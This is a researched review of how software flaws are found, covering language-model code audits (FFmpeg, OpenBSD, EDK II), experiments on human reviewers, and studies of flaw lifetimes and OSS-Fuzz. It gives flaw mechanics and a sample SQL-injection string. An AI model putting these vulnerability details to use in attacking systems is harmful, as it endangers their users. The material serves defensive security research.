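Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical, though Firefox was not affected because it checks certificates with another component. Programs that use NSS to verify signed emails or documents, such as Thunderbird and LibreOffice, were probably affected. Ormandy credits the design of Firefox's component with protecting it, but thinks it debatable whether this was more than luck, since the component's developers would probably have allowed RSA-PSS signatures eventually.

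### How language models audit code

By 2026 language models could audit code with much less guidance than Big Sleep had needed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the method Anthropic used with a model it announced that April. They put a program and its source code in a container with no Internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability.

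The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads data from the Internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on its own file, starting with the highest ratings. Each copy reads the code, looks for possible flaws and runs the program to check them, adding debugging code if necessary. It then reports either that no flaw exists or describes a flaw and provides an input that demonstrates it. Another copy discards reports about trivial problems, and human specialists check the most severe ones before the program's maintainers receive them.

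The security researcher Thomas Ptacek called this kind of tool "a superset of both fuzzing and static analysis" in a discussion reported by InfoQ (2026). Static analysers produce long lists of possible errors that people have to check. Fuzzers produce real crashes without explanations, and some of those crashes stay unresolved for months. A model can flag possible flaws, test them, and show how an attacker's data would reach the faulty line. Drake did something similar by hand when he read Stagefright's code while his fuzzer was crashing it.

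A model can identify that a variable has 16 bits and test what happens at 65,536, even if no earlier test has come near that number. A fuzzer learns only from signals such as new coverage. The model is much slower per test, though, and its guesses are often wrong.

Wrong guesses matter less when there is a reliable oracle, meaning a way to check whether a bug is real. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. All 112 bug reports that an earlier Anthropic model had sent to Firefox's developers were genuine. Errors that break a program's own rules, such as a missing permission check, have no such oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find such errors, and the simplest worked best.

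People still have to check what the models report, and they are slow. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini had hundreds more possible flaws in the Linux kernel that somebody still had to sort through. Specialists who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89 percent of cases, and to within one level in 98 percent.

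Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the code. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and gained complete control of ten fully patched programs. Its two predecessors each caused only one crash in the middle category and none above it. Because OSS-Fuzz fuzzes these projects continuously, the results are evidence that fuzzing misses many flaws, and they are broader evidence than any single famous case. They don't show how many of those flaws were in code that the fuzz targets had reached.

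### FFmpeg and the 65,536th slice

Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. Most major services that handle video rely on FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without revealing the problem, according to Anthropic's account in PiunikaWeb (2026).

H.264 divides each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into one or more slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes has to read a neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Before decoding, it fills the table with −1, meaning "no slice yet".

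Each entry in the table holds a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535, so −1, the mark for "no slice", is stored as 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits and can go much higher. Slice numbers start at 0, so the 65,536th slice in a picture gets the number 65,535, the same as the mark for "no slice". When the decoder handles a block at the edge of that slice, it compares the block's slice number with the empty entry beside it. They match, so the decoder treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour and writes outside its memory.

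Real videos have only a handful of slices per picture, and almost any mutation of one leaves it with a few. To reach 65,535, the slice number that triggers the flaw, a file needs that many earlier slices in the same picture. If the slice numbers in those five million runs had instead been spread evenly over all 65,536 values, 65,535 would have come up about 76 times.

Coverage guidance helps little here. AFL puts all counts of 128 or more into one group, so it can't detect progress from 128 slices towards 65,536. Even at five bytes per slice, the file would exceed 300 kB, while Zalewski advises keeping seeds below 1 kB. If each slice contains at least one block of its own, the picture needs nearly 17 million pixels, or 4,096 by 4,096. A fuzzer that prioritises small, fast inputs selects against such files.

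A person could have written a test with 65,536 slices in an afternoon, but only after noticing that the number mattered. Noticing this required connecting the size of the table's entries, the size of the counter and the value that filled the empty table, each of which is harmless alone. SQLite's `generate_series` flaw also came from using −1 as a special value in a field that otherwise held ordinary numbers.

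The weakness dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the decoder, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it. That is true as far as anyone knows, but nobody has counted how many people had read those lines, or how closely. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, because it sells the models.

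The flaw was fairly minor. It let an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, but Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for sending working patches. The search took several hundred runs over the code and cost roughly $10,000. It also found several other vulnerabilities, three of which the developers had fixed by April.

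### The cost of finding OpenBSD's flaw

The oldest flaw Mythos Preview had found at the time was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security more than almost any other. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections. It was in the code for selective acknowledgement, a feature OpenBSD added in 1998 that lets one computer tell another which parts of a transmission have arrived.

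The computers number the bytes they send with 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero. OpenBSD determined which of two numbers came first from the sign of their difference, which works as long as they are less than about two billion apart. It checked the end of an acknowledged range but not the start, so a start that was far out of range could register as both before one position and after a later one. OpenBSD then followed a null pointer and crashed.

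A reviewer could have read the last part of this code and concluded that it was unsafe only under a condition no number could meet, which would have been correct with ordinary arithmetic. To find the flaw, a fuzzer would have had to carry on a valid network exchange and then pick a starting point in the right distant range, and most testing tools are built to keep such numbers plausible. Sulley had hidden Heartbleed in a similar way by correcting message lengths.

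The run that found the flaw cost less than 50 dollars, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. Their roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD also produced several dozen other findings and cost just under 20,000 dollars in total, which is the fair figure to compare with the cost of an audit.

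Another of the model's discoveries, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, led to a dispute about credit. Anthropic used the flaw to demonstrate how well the model could write attacks. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile blog post, points out that software from MIT had contained the same code, which MIT fixed in 2007. The post argues that the model had seen that fix during training and was only retrieving it. Seeing the fix may have helped the model, though the post can't show that it did. The history reflects at least as badly on human review, because FreeBSD imported the faulty code a year after MIT had repaired its own copy, and anyone could have compared the two.

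### EDK II, found twice in one year

EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use in their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer turns on. In 2026 Google and Anthropic each found the same critical flaw in the part of EDK II that starts a machine over a network. Companies use this feature to set up many servers at once. The code miscalculated the length of certain error messages, so an oversized message could overflow a fixed buffer.

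The calculation error entered the code in April 2008. In November 2010 developers carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system, which is why early reports called the flaw 16 years old instead of 18. According to Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026), maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it.

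Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the usual claim that reviewers read code for years and miss a flaw in it. Auditors had reviewed the code, and in January 2024 researchers disclosed nine flaws in the same package's IPv6 code, known together as PixieFail, but this flaw remained. However, The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026 TianoCore, the project behind EDK II, ranked the package first among its unmaintained packages in need of attention.

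Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates, and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's unreleased model found the flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix and tests, which Anthropic's researchers checked before passing the fix on.

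The two discoveries were independent, and such overlaps help estimate how many flaws are left. This one has also caused confusion over who deserves credit. Google found the flaw about four months before Anthropic, but the headline of MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) names Anthropic first and adds that Google found it too. TianoCore published a warning on 22 October, but many accounts date the disclosure to 30 November, when Anthropic published its own report.

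TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10. An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time it is starting over the network. The attack is certain to crash the machine and stop it from starting, but running code also requires knowing exactly which firmware the machine has. Google's researchers ran code this way in a laboratory and started an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent this, was switched on.

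A fix exists, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that it could take months to reach machines in use, because each manufacturer has to include it in its own firmware. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) excerpts a report by Ars Technica's Dan Goodin, who called the case "yet another botched" one, after PHP flaws made public the same month.

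### curl and PHP

In 2026, one model searched curl, a program and library for transferring data over the Internet, and found a single flaw. Later searches found many more. The number of flaws found in one search is only a lower limit on the number present, because a different model, or the same model with other instructions, may look in places that the first search missed.

In May, the security firm Calif published a 21-year-old flaw in PHP, a language programmers have used to write much of the web. The flaws that Goodin referred to were disclosed that October. A developer reading the code had noted the root problem in 2024, about two years before the disclosure, but the flaws were still in PHP when other people found out how to exploit them.

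## Experiments on how many flaws human reviewers find

Heartbleed, EDK II and the other cases show that reviewers can miss a serious flaw, but not how often they do. Nobody knows how many people read the faulty lines, or how many similar flaws reviewers caught before release. To measure how often reviewers miss flaws, researchers have given developers code with known flaws and counted how many the developers found. Others have searched the records of large projects for flaws that reviewers caught and flaws they let through.

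### Code with known flaws

In an experiment reported in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between them may have come from how readily they reported a suspicion rather than how well they could recognise a flaw.

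In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested whether some missing input checks are easier to notice than others. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations, without knowing that the experiment was about security. The code came in two versions, each of which failed to check something the user had entered.

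One version inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command. A user who typed `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID would make the command's condition always true, a textbook attack called SQL injection. The other version accepted an amount without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. This flaw is more like Heartbleed, where OpenSSL used a length sent by another computer without checking it.

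Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65 percent) found the SQL injection. Of the 66 who reviewed the second version, 14 (21 percent) found the missing limit. The first rate is about three times the second. Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found because they compare odds rather than percentages. Many who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice. The missing limit has no such familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to think of the negative number unprompted.

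The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the remaining 28 people found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing limit. The other 45 of the 66 participants never found it, although they knew that the 145 lines of code were faulty. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The warning may not account for all 20 late discoveries, because no comparison group reread the code without one.

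The experiment included the ordinary bug to check whether participants were making an effort. About half of them found it in the first review. Finding it had no significant relationship with finding the vulnerability, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason they missed the vulnerability.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Reviewers in the first experiment often said they had been looking at other aspects of the code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simple request would change that. They gave 150 people 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

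The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth received the same instructions as the second and a checklist. One group's checklist was general and had 22 items, while the other's had only the seven items relevant to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

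| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's headline figure is an eightfold increase in the odds of finding a flaw when reviewers received the request. Each person had two flaws to find. The group without the request found 8 of a possible 66, or 12 percent. The other groups together found 127 of 234, or 54 percent, which is about four and a half times the rate.

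The only person who found the logged password without being asked to consider security worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Another reviewer, who missed the use of MD5, said they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment". If the people doing that assessment assume the reviewers have already checked for such flaws, nobody checks for them. Henson's position when he reviewed the heartbeat code was probably closer to that of the reviewers who weren't asked to consider security.

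The checklists brought no significant further improvement. This is some evidence against Wheeler's suggestion that a checklist would probably have stopped Heartbleed, but it doesn't refute it. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. For MD5, the researchers' statistical model is compatible with the tailored checklist having any effect from more than halving the odds of finding the flaw to quadrupling them. Some people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Others read it but did not know that MD5 was unsafe, so a reminder to check the method couldn't help them.

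These results also give a rough idea of how many reviewers a project would need. If each reviewer independently has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, the chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the rates in the table, it takes 98 reviewers without the request, or 5 with it, to have a 95 percent chance that somebody notices the logged password. The figure of 98 is very uncertain because only one person without the request noticed it. Real reviewers also share training and habits, and may rely on each other, so adding a colleague usually helps less than this formula implies. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), a study of developers' views, repeats an earlier warning that manual review may be impractical because several people have to inspect the same code.

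Professional reviewers might do better or worse in their daily work. The participants saw all the relevant code on one page, while a reviewer of Bash or OpenSSL may have to follow a value through several files. But the participants did not know the code, and had little incentive beyond a five-dollar donation to charity. Most people who opened the link to either experiment did not finish it, so those who did may not be typical.

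Few of the participants were specialists, who may do much better. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the code, and both found both flaws. Two people are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but the result fits Mehta's discovery of Heartbleed during a deliberate audit. None of the experiments reproduces years of repeated reading. Maintainers who return to a file every few months may understand it better each time or may stop questioning it, so they differ from sixty-six people who each read it once, on their own. The experiments also measure people working without language models, which developers did not yet commonly use to read code.

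### Flaws that Chromium OS reviewers caught and missed

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied records of reviewers' everyday work on Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change must be reviewed. They searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments containing any of 105 security-related keywords, then read the promising ones and found 516 in which somebody had caught a security flaw. They also took 239 fixed security flaws from the project's bug tracker and traced them back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

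| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Clashes between parallel threads | 182 | 23 |
| Wrong calculation, including integer overflow | 65 | 17 |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Missing or faulty input checks | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
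| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Wrong conversion between types of data | 1 | 16 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers are good at finding flaws they can recognise from a few lines, but worse at finding those that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it. A call to a dangerous function is visible on one line, but noticing that a program uses memory after releasing it requires knowing everything that happened to that memory in between. The input checks also fit the experiments, in which most people did not notice that a limit was missing.

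The researchers gathered the caught and missed flaws from different places, so these numbers are not detection rates, and reviewers did not necessarily miss 89 percent of the faulty input checks. Searching twice as many review comments would have raised the numbers in the first column but not the second.

The keywords probably also exaggerated the contrast. They included "race", "deadlock", "leak" and the names of several dangerous functions, but not "validate" or "sanitize". A reviewer who wrote "shouldn't we check the range here?" would have caught a missing input check without using any keywords. The second column is also biased, because it contains only flaws that somebody later found.

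Reviewers of the closely related Chromium browser seem to have had different weaknesses. In a manual study of 114 security issues they had caught and 71 they had missed, the missed issues were mostly specific to a programming language, such as buffer overflows, or to the browser's subject matter. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers had caught most of the buffer errors. The results may differ because of the projects or how the researchers collected and classified the flaws. It is therefore safer to conclude that reviewers miss some kinds of flaw more than others than to rely on either study's ranking of them.

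Despite these doubts, the table suggests that fuzzing would add most by finding uses of memory after its release, which AddressSanitizer readily detects but reviewers seem to find hard to spot. Faulty access control is a bigger worry, because fuzzers seldom detect it and Chromium OS reviewers also let many such flaws through.

Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw if the change affected many directories, and more likely if the review took longer or if the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. The odds of catching a flaw were about four and a half times as high when the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because people read such changes more carefully. Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch flaws. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were tired or rushed, but projects may also give their most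 experienced reviewers the most difficult changes.

### More people on the same file

The number of reviewers made no significant difference in Chromium OS. This is some evidence against Raymond's claim about many eyeballs, and research on the Linux kernel seems to go further. *Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) compared the known vulnerabilities in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel with records of who had changed each file. Files that many developers had changed were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, a pattern Meneely and Williams call "too many cooks in the kitchen".

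This doesn't mean that the extra developers caused the flaws. Suppose a project has 100 difficult files, each with 20 developers and a 10 percent chance of a flaw, and 900 simple files, each with 3 developers and a 1 percent chance. Files with many developers are then ten times as likely to have a flaw, even if the number of developers has no effect. Important files also attract more people looking for flaws, and the study could count only flaws that somebody had found. An earlier report, *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, used similar records to predict which kernel files were vulnerable. The pattern can help with that whatever its cause, since a project can send its auditors to the files with the most developers.

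Changing a file is also different from reviewing it, and the best comparison for reviewers comes from an analysis of 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in the Chromium browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjusting for file size, probably because projects assign more reviewers to risky code. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review security fixes. This fits the experiments, where attention to security mattered a great deal and general experience mattered less.

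Braz and colleagues cite research on more than three thousand open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. That result is compatible with the Chromium ones, because some review can help a project even if a fourth reviewer adds little.

### Different methods on the same software

Another way to judge human effort is to search the same program by several methods and compare the results. In 2011 Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams did this with two medical records systems. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams added a third in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013). Each of the three has between about 278,000 and 487,000 lines of code.

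They compared four methods. In systematic manual testing, a person writes a plan of attacks on the running program and carries them out one by one. In exploratory manual testing, the person improvises. In automated penetration testing, a tool attacks the program. The fourth method is static analysis. Neither manual method involves reading code, so the comparison is between people and tools, not between code review and fuzzing. The automated penetration testing tools also worked without the source code, unlike AFL.

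The methods found largely different flaws. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, such as a page that fails to require a login, while static analysis found the most coding mistakes. Automated penetration testing found the most vulnerabilities per hour, but the hours included only the time people spent examining possible vulnerabilities, not setting up the tools.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory manual testing found more severe ones. This time the manual methods found at least as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated ones. The ranking by speed therefore seems to depend on the program, the tools and the testers.

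In both studies, each method found flaws the others missed, so finding nothing with one method is weak evidence that another would find nothing. Elder and colleagues advise anyone who wants to find "all" vulnerabilities to use as many methods as they can afford, which can be expensive. Four graduate students worked on their own study, for a total of eleven months full time and another twenty part time, and they also had help from an undergraduate and used the assignments of a large security class. They could compare the methods only with each other, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities OpenMRS contains.

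## How long flaws last, measured across many projects

Experiments on reviewers measure what people miss in one sitting, but in a real project a flaw can stay in the code for years while developers, testers and attackers all have chances to find it. Researchers have used projects' records to measure a flaw's lifetime, the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. Heartbleed's lifetime was 828 days, which is short for OpenSSL.

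*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found that flaws in 11 open-source projects, written mainly in C or C++, lasted about four years on average. The average covers only the flaws whose fixes the researchers could find in the projects' records, which were 5,914 of the 11,959 listed for these projects in the CVE catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities.

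### Dating a flaw from its repair

Projects usually record when they fixed a flaw, but seldom when it entered the code. For 1,171 flaws in Linux, Chromium and the web server httpd, developers or other researchers had already traced the origin. Alexopoulos and colleagues used the fixes to estimate when the other flaws were introduced. Git, which most projects use to track changes, has a `blame` command that shows which earlier change last modified each line. A fix usually alters lines close to the flaw, so the dates of those lines help estimate its age.

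If the fix removes a line, the method looks up that line. If it adds a missing length check, there is no faulty line to look up, so the method uses the lines just before and after the new code. The search often leads to several earlier changes. The estimate is then the average of their dates, weighted by how often the search led to each:

*d* = (*b*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>) / (*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub>)

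Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the date of an earlier change and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the search led to it. If three lines date from January 2010 and one from January 2014, the estimate is January 2011.

On the 1,171 flaws of known origin, the method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average. The errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so an estimate for a single flaw can easily be off by two and a half years. Averages are more reliable because errors in opposite directions cancel. The estimated margin of error is about 176 days for an average of 100 flaws and 395 days for an average of 20. These margins assume that the method has no consistent bias in the eight projects where it could not be checked.

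In 2017 Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, had used the same command more cautiously on over 3,000 flaws in 682 projects. They dated each flaw by the most recent date among the lines that its fix changed or removed, which gives a lower limit on its lifetime. If somebody had tidied one of those lines a week before the fix, the flaw would seem to be a week old. Even so, half of the projects had a median lifetime above 438 days, and a third of all the flaws had lasted more than three years. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this rule on their 1,171 flaws, it underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average.

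### Lifetimes in eleven projects

| Project | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video library) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux (kernel) | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU (virtual machines) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| httpd (web server) | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Postgres (database) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
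| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP (programming language) | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump (network analyser) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All flaws together | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Heartbleed lasted less than a third as long as the average OpenSSL flaw. Severity seems to have little to do with how soon people find a flaw. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between the two (−0.06).

Taken together, the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the curve that describes radioactive decay. The share of flaws that last longer than *t* days is about *e*<sup>−*t*/1501</sup>, where 1,501 days is the average lifetime. The formula predicts that half the flaws are gone after 1,041 days, and the observed figure is 1,078. The formula fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98 percent of the flaws. One flaw in ten lasted more than nine and a half years.

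If every flaw had the same constant chance of discovery, the lifetimes would follow this curve. About 22 percent of the remaining flaws would disappear each year, and a flaw that had survived ten years would be no more likely to be found in the next year than a new one. Alexopoulos and colleagues say their results fit the view that people find a project's flaws in random order.

The individual projects fit an exponential curve less well than the combined data does. In an exponential distribution, the median is 69 percent of the average. The figure is 72 percent for all the flaws together, but between 77 and 81 percent in Linux, Firefox and Chromium, and over 100 percent in tcpdump. Some of the close fit in the combined data therefore comes from mixing projects with different averages. A growing project also adds more new code every year, so many of the flaws it fixes will be young, whether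 or not old flaws are harder to find.

Across all projects, memory and resource errors lasted 1,634 days on average and faulty input checks 1,354, a statistically significant difference. Within Linux, Firefox or Chromium alone, the differences between types were not significant, and in Firefox faulty input checks lasted longer (1,409 days) than memory errors (1,303). The overall gap arose because projects where flaws last longer also have a different mix of flaw types.

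Li and Paxson had found much wider gaps, with lifetimes ranging from 230 days for SQL injection to 781 for buffer overflows, and the gaps remained when they gave each project equal weight. Both results may be right, since their sample included many small web applications, which the later study left out. An even spread of lifetimes is also consistent with the uneven record of Chromium OS reviewers, because a flaw's lifetime starts when the change enters the code, which excludes flaws that reviewers caught before then.

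The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think that developers probably add flaws at least as fast as they remove them, and that the flaws age along with the code. If developers were instead adding fewer flaws, leaving mainly old ones to fix, young flaws should have become rarer among the fixes, but the distribution of ages kept its shape and only stretched.

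Lines with flaws are younger than the average line, and in Chromium the difference is widening, which the researchers see as a hopeful sign that the oldest code may have become safe. The difference could also arise because nobody is searching the oldest code, but they doubt that flaw hunters treat old and very old code differently. Language models have since found flaws between 17 and 27 years old in FreeBSD, EDK II and OpenBSD, so old code with few reported flaws is not necessarily safe.

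### Flaws that have no measured lifetime

These lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. A flaw still hidden when the researchers collected their data had no fix and no CVE number, so the average could not include it.

Suppose developers add 100 flaws to a program in 2010. Over the next ten years, people find the 50 easier ones after two years on average, and nobody finds the other 50. A researcher in 2020 would measure an average lifetime of two years, but the average for all 100 flaws is already six years because the other 50 are ten years old. If a new tool then exposes those 50, the measured average rises to six years, even though the program has become safer.

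Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which counts those patients as having lived at least until then. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to study how programming languages and project features affect the lifetimes of software flaws. But nobody has a list of undiscovered flaws like the one a trial has of its living patients.

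How far back the records go also limits what researchers can measure. Linux's Git history begins only in 2005. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded flaws already present in the first version recorded there from the set they used to check their method, because nobody could say how much older those flaws were. Li and Paxson add that researchers may prefer to look for certain types of flaw and to publish the severe ones, so the catalogue partly reflects these preferences.

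The long lifetimes show that review, testing and use together were slow to expose these flaws. But as with the famous cases, nobody recorded who had read the code, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to poor reading.

### Whether fuzzing shortened lifetimes in Linux

Coverage-guided fuzzing spread through open-source software from about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to affect flaw lifetimes in two stages. Fuzzers would first find the very old flaws that had accumulated, which would raise the average lifetime. Once those were gone, fuzzers would find new flaws soon after developers wrote them, and the average would drop well below its old level.

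To test whether fuzzing affected how long flaws last, the researchers plotted the average lifetimes of Linux flaws by year of repair, from 2011 to 2020, with one line for memory flaws and another for all other types. Fuzzers mainly find memory errors, so the first line should have risen and then fallen relative to the second. It did neither, and the two lines showed no clear difference. In the paper's summary, the researchers say in general terms that fuzzers did not significantly reduce the lifetimes of memory flaws, but this comparison covers only Linux.

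The data are also a weak test of whether fuzzing helps, because they include only flaws with CVE numbers. Linux developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels. Most of these never received a number, some because they were fixed before the next release and others because their effect on security was unclear. The bugs that fuzzing caught soonest were therefore the least likely to be included.

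Suppose 20 flaws enter a program each year, and without fuzzing people find each one after four years. Then a fuzzer catches 15 of them within a week, before release, and nobody requests CVE numbers for those. The other five still last four years. The average lifetime of flaws with CVE numbers stays at four years, while the average for all 20 drops to about one.

The comparison group also included flaws that fuzzing can expose, because the researchers counted clashes between parallel threads among the other types, and fuzzers with the right checks can find those too. People also kept finding old flaws. Of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin, four were memory-related flaws in Linux that had lasted around 5,000 days, close to the longest lifetime measurable with records starting in 2005. Syzkaller found two of the four, both in the code for USB devices.

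Linux's USB code had long been fuzzed. Andrey Konovalov reported one batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, after resuming the work. Other researchers then built a fuzzer that imitated USB devices and found more flaws in versions of Linux that people had already fuzzed extensively. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that calling even a small part of a large system "already fuzzed" can mislead. The rise they expected may have lasted longer than they assumed because each new technique exposed more old flaws.

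### OSS-Fuzz and its bug reports

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, has much fuller records of what fuzzers find. Google launched it in 2016, after fuzzing parts of its Chrome browser had uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities and other bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. Its partners included the Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund that had supported OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. Of these bugs, 264 were potential vulnerabilities.

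A project that joins OSS-Fuzz supplies fuzz targets and build instructions. The service regularly builds the project's latest version and fuzzes it. When an input causes a failure, OSS-Fuzz checks that the bug is new, shrinks the input, finds the range of changes that introduced the bug, and files a private report. It then reruns the input until the failure disappears. The report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first.

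By January 2025, Shirai and colleagues had collected 72,660 reports from 1,201 projects, 56,173 of them marked "fixed". According to Google (2024), the service had reported and helped fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 reports from 316 projects. More than half concerned bugs that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory. About 14 percent concerned errors that could leak the contents of memory, as Heartbleed did, and 2 percent concerned buffer over-writes. The researchers could link only 98 of the bugs to a CVE number, so a study based on CVE numbers, like the one on Linux, would miss nearly all the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds.

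OSS-Fuzz detected half of these bugs within 5 days of their introduction, and developers fixed half of those they repaired within another 5.3 days. The median detection time was 12 days for integer overflows and 32 days for hangs. These figures may overstate the improvement on lifetimes of four years, because Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own estimate of when each bug appeared, and the service can't date a bug to before it began testing the project.

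In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) started from 44,102 reports, looked for the change that fixed each bug, and used Git's `blame` command to find the change that had probably introduced it. This worked for only 8,048 bugs, whose median lifetime was 324 days. About 47 percent of these bugs were older than their project's first OSS-Fuzz report. The median time from report to fix was 2 days, so nearly all of a typical bug's lifetime had passed before OSS-Fuzz reported it.

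Keller and colleagues compare their 324 days with Li and Paxson's 438 and conclude that fuzzers find problems faster. The two numbers are hard to compare:

- The 438 days is a median of project medians, and the equivalent figure for the fuzzing bugs is 303.5 days.
- Li and Paxson counted only vulnerabilities, while OSS-Fuzz classed just 21 percent of its bugs as related to security.
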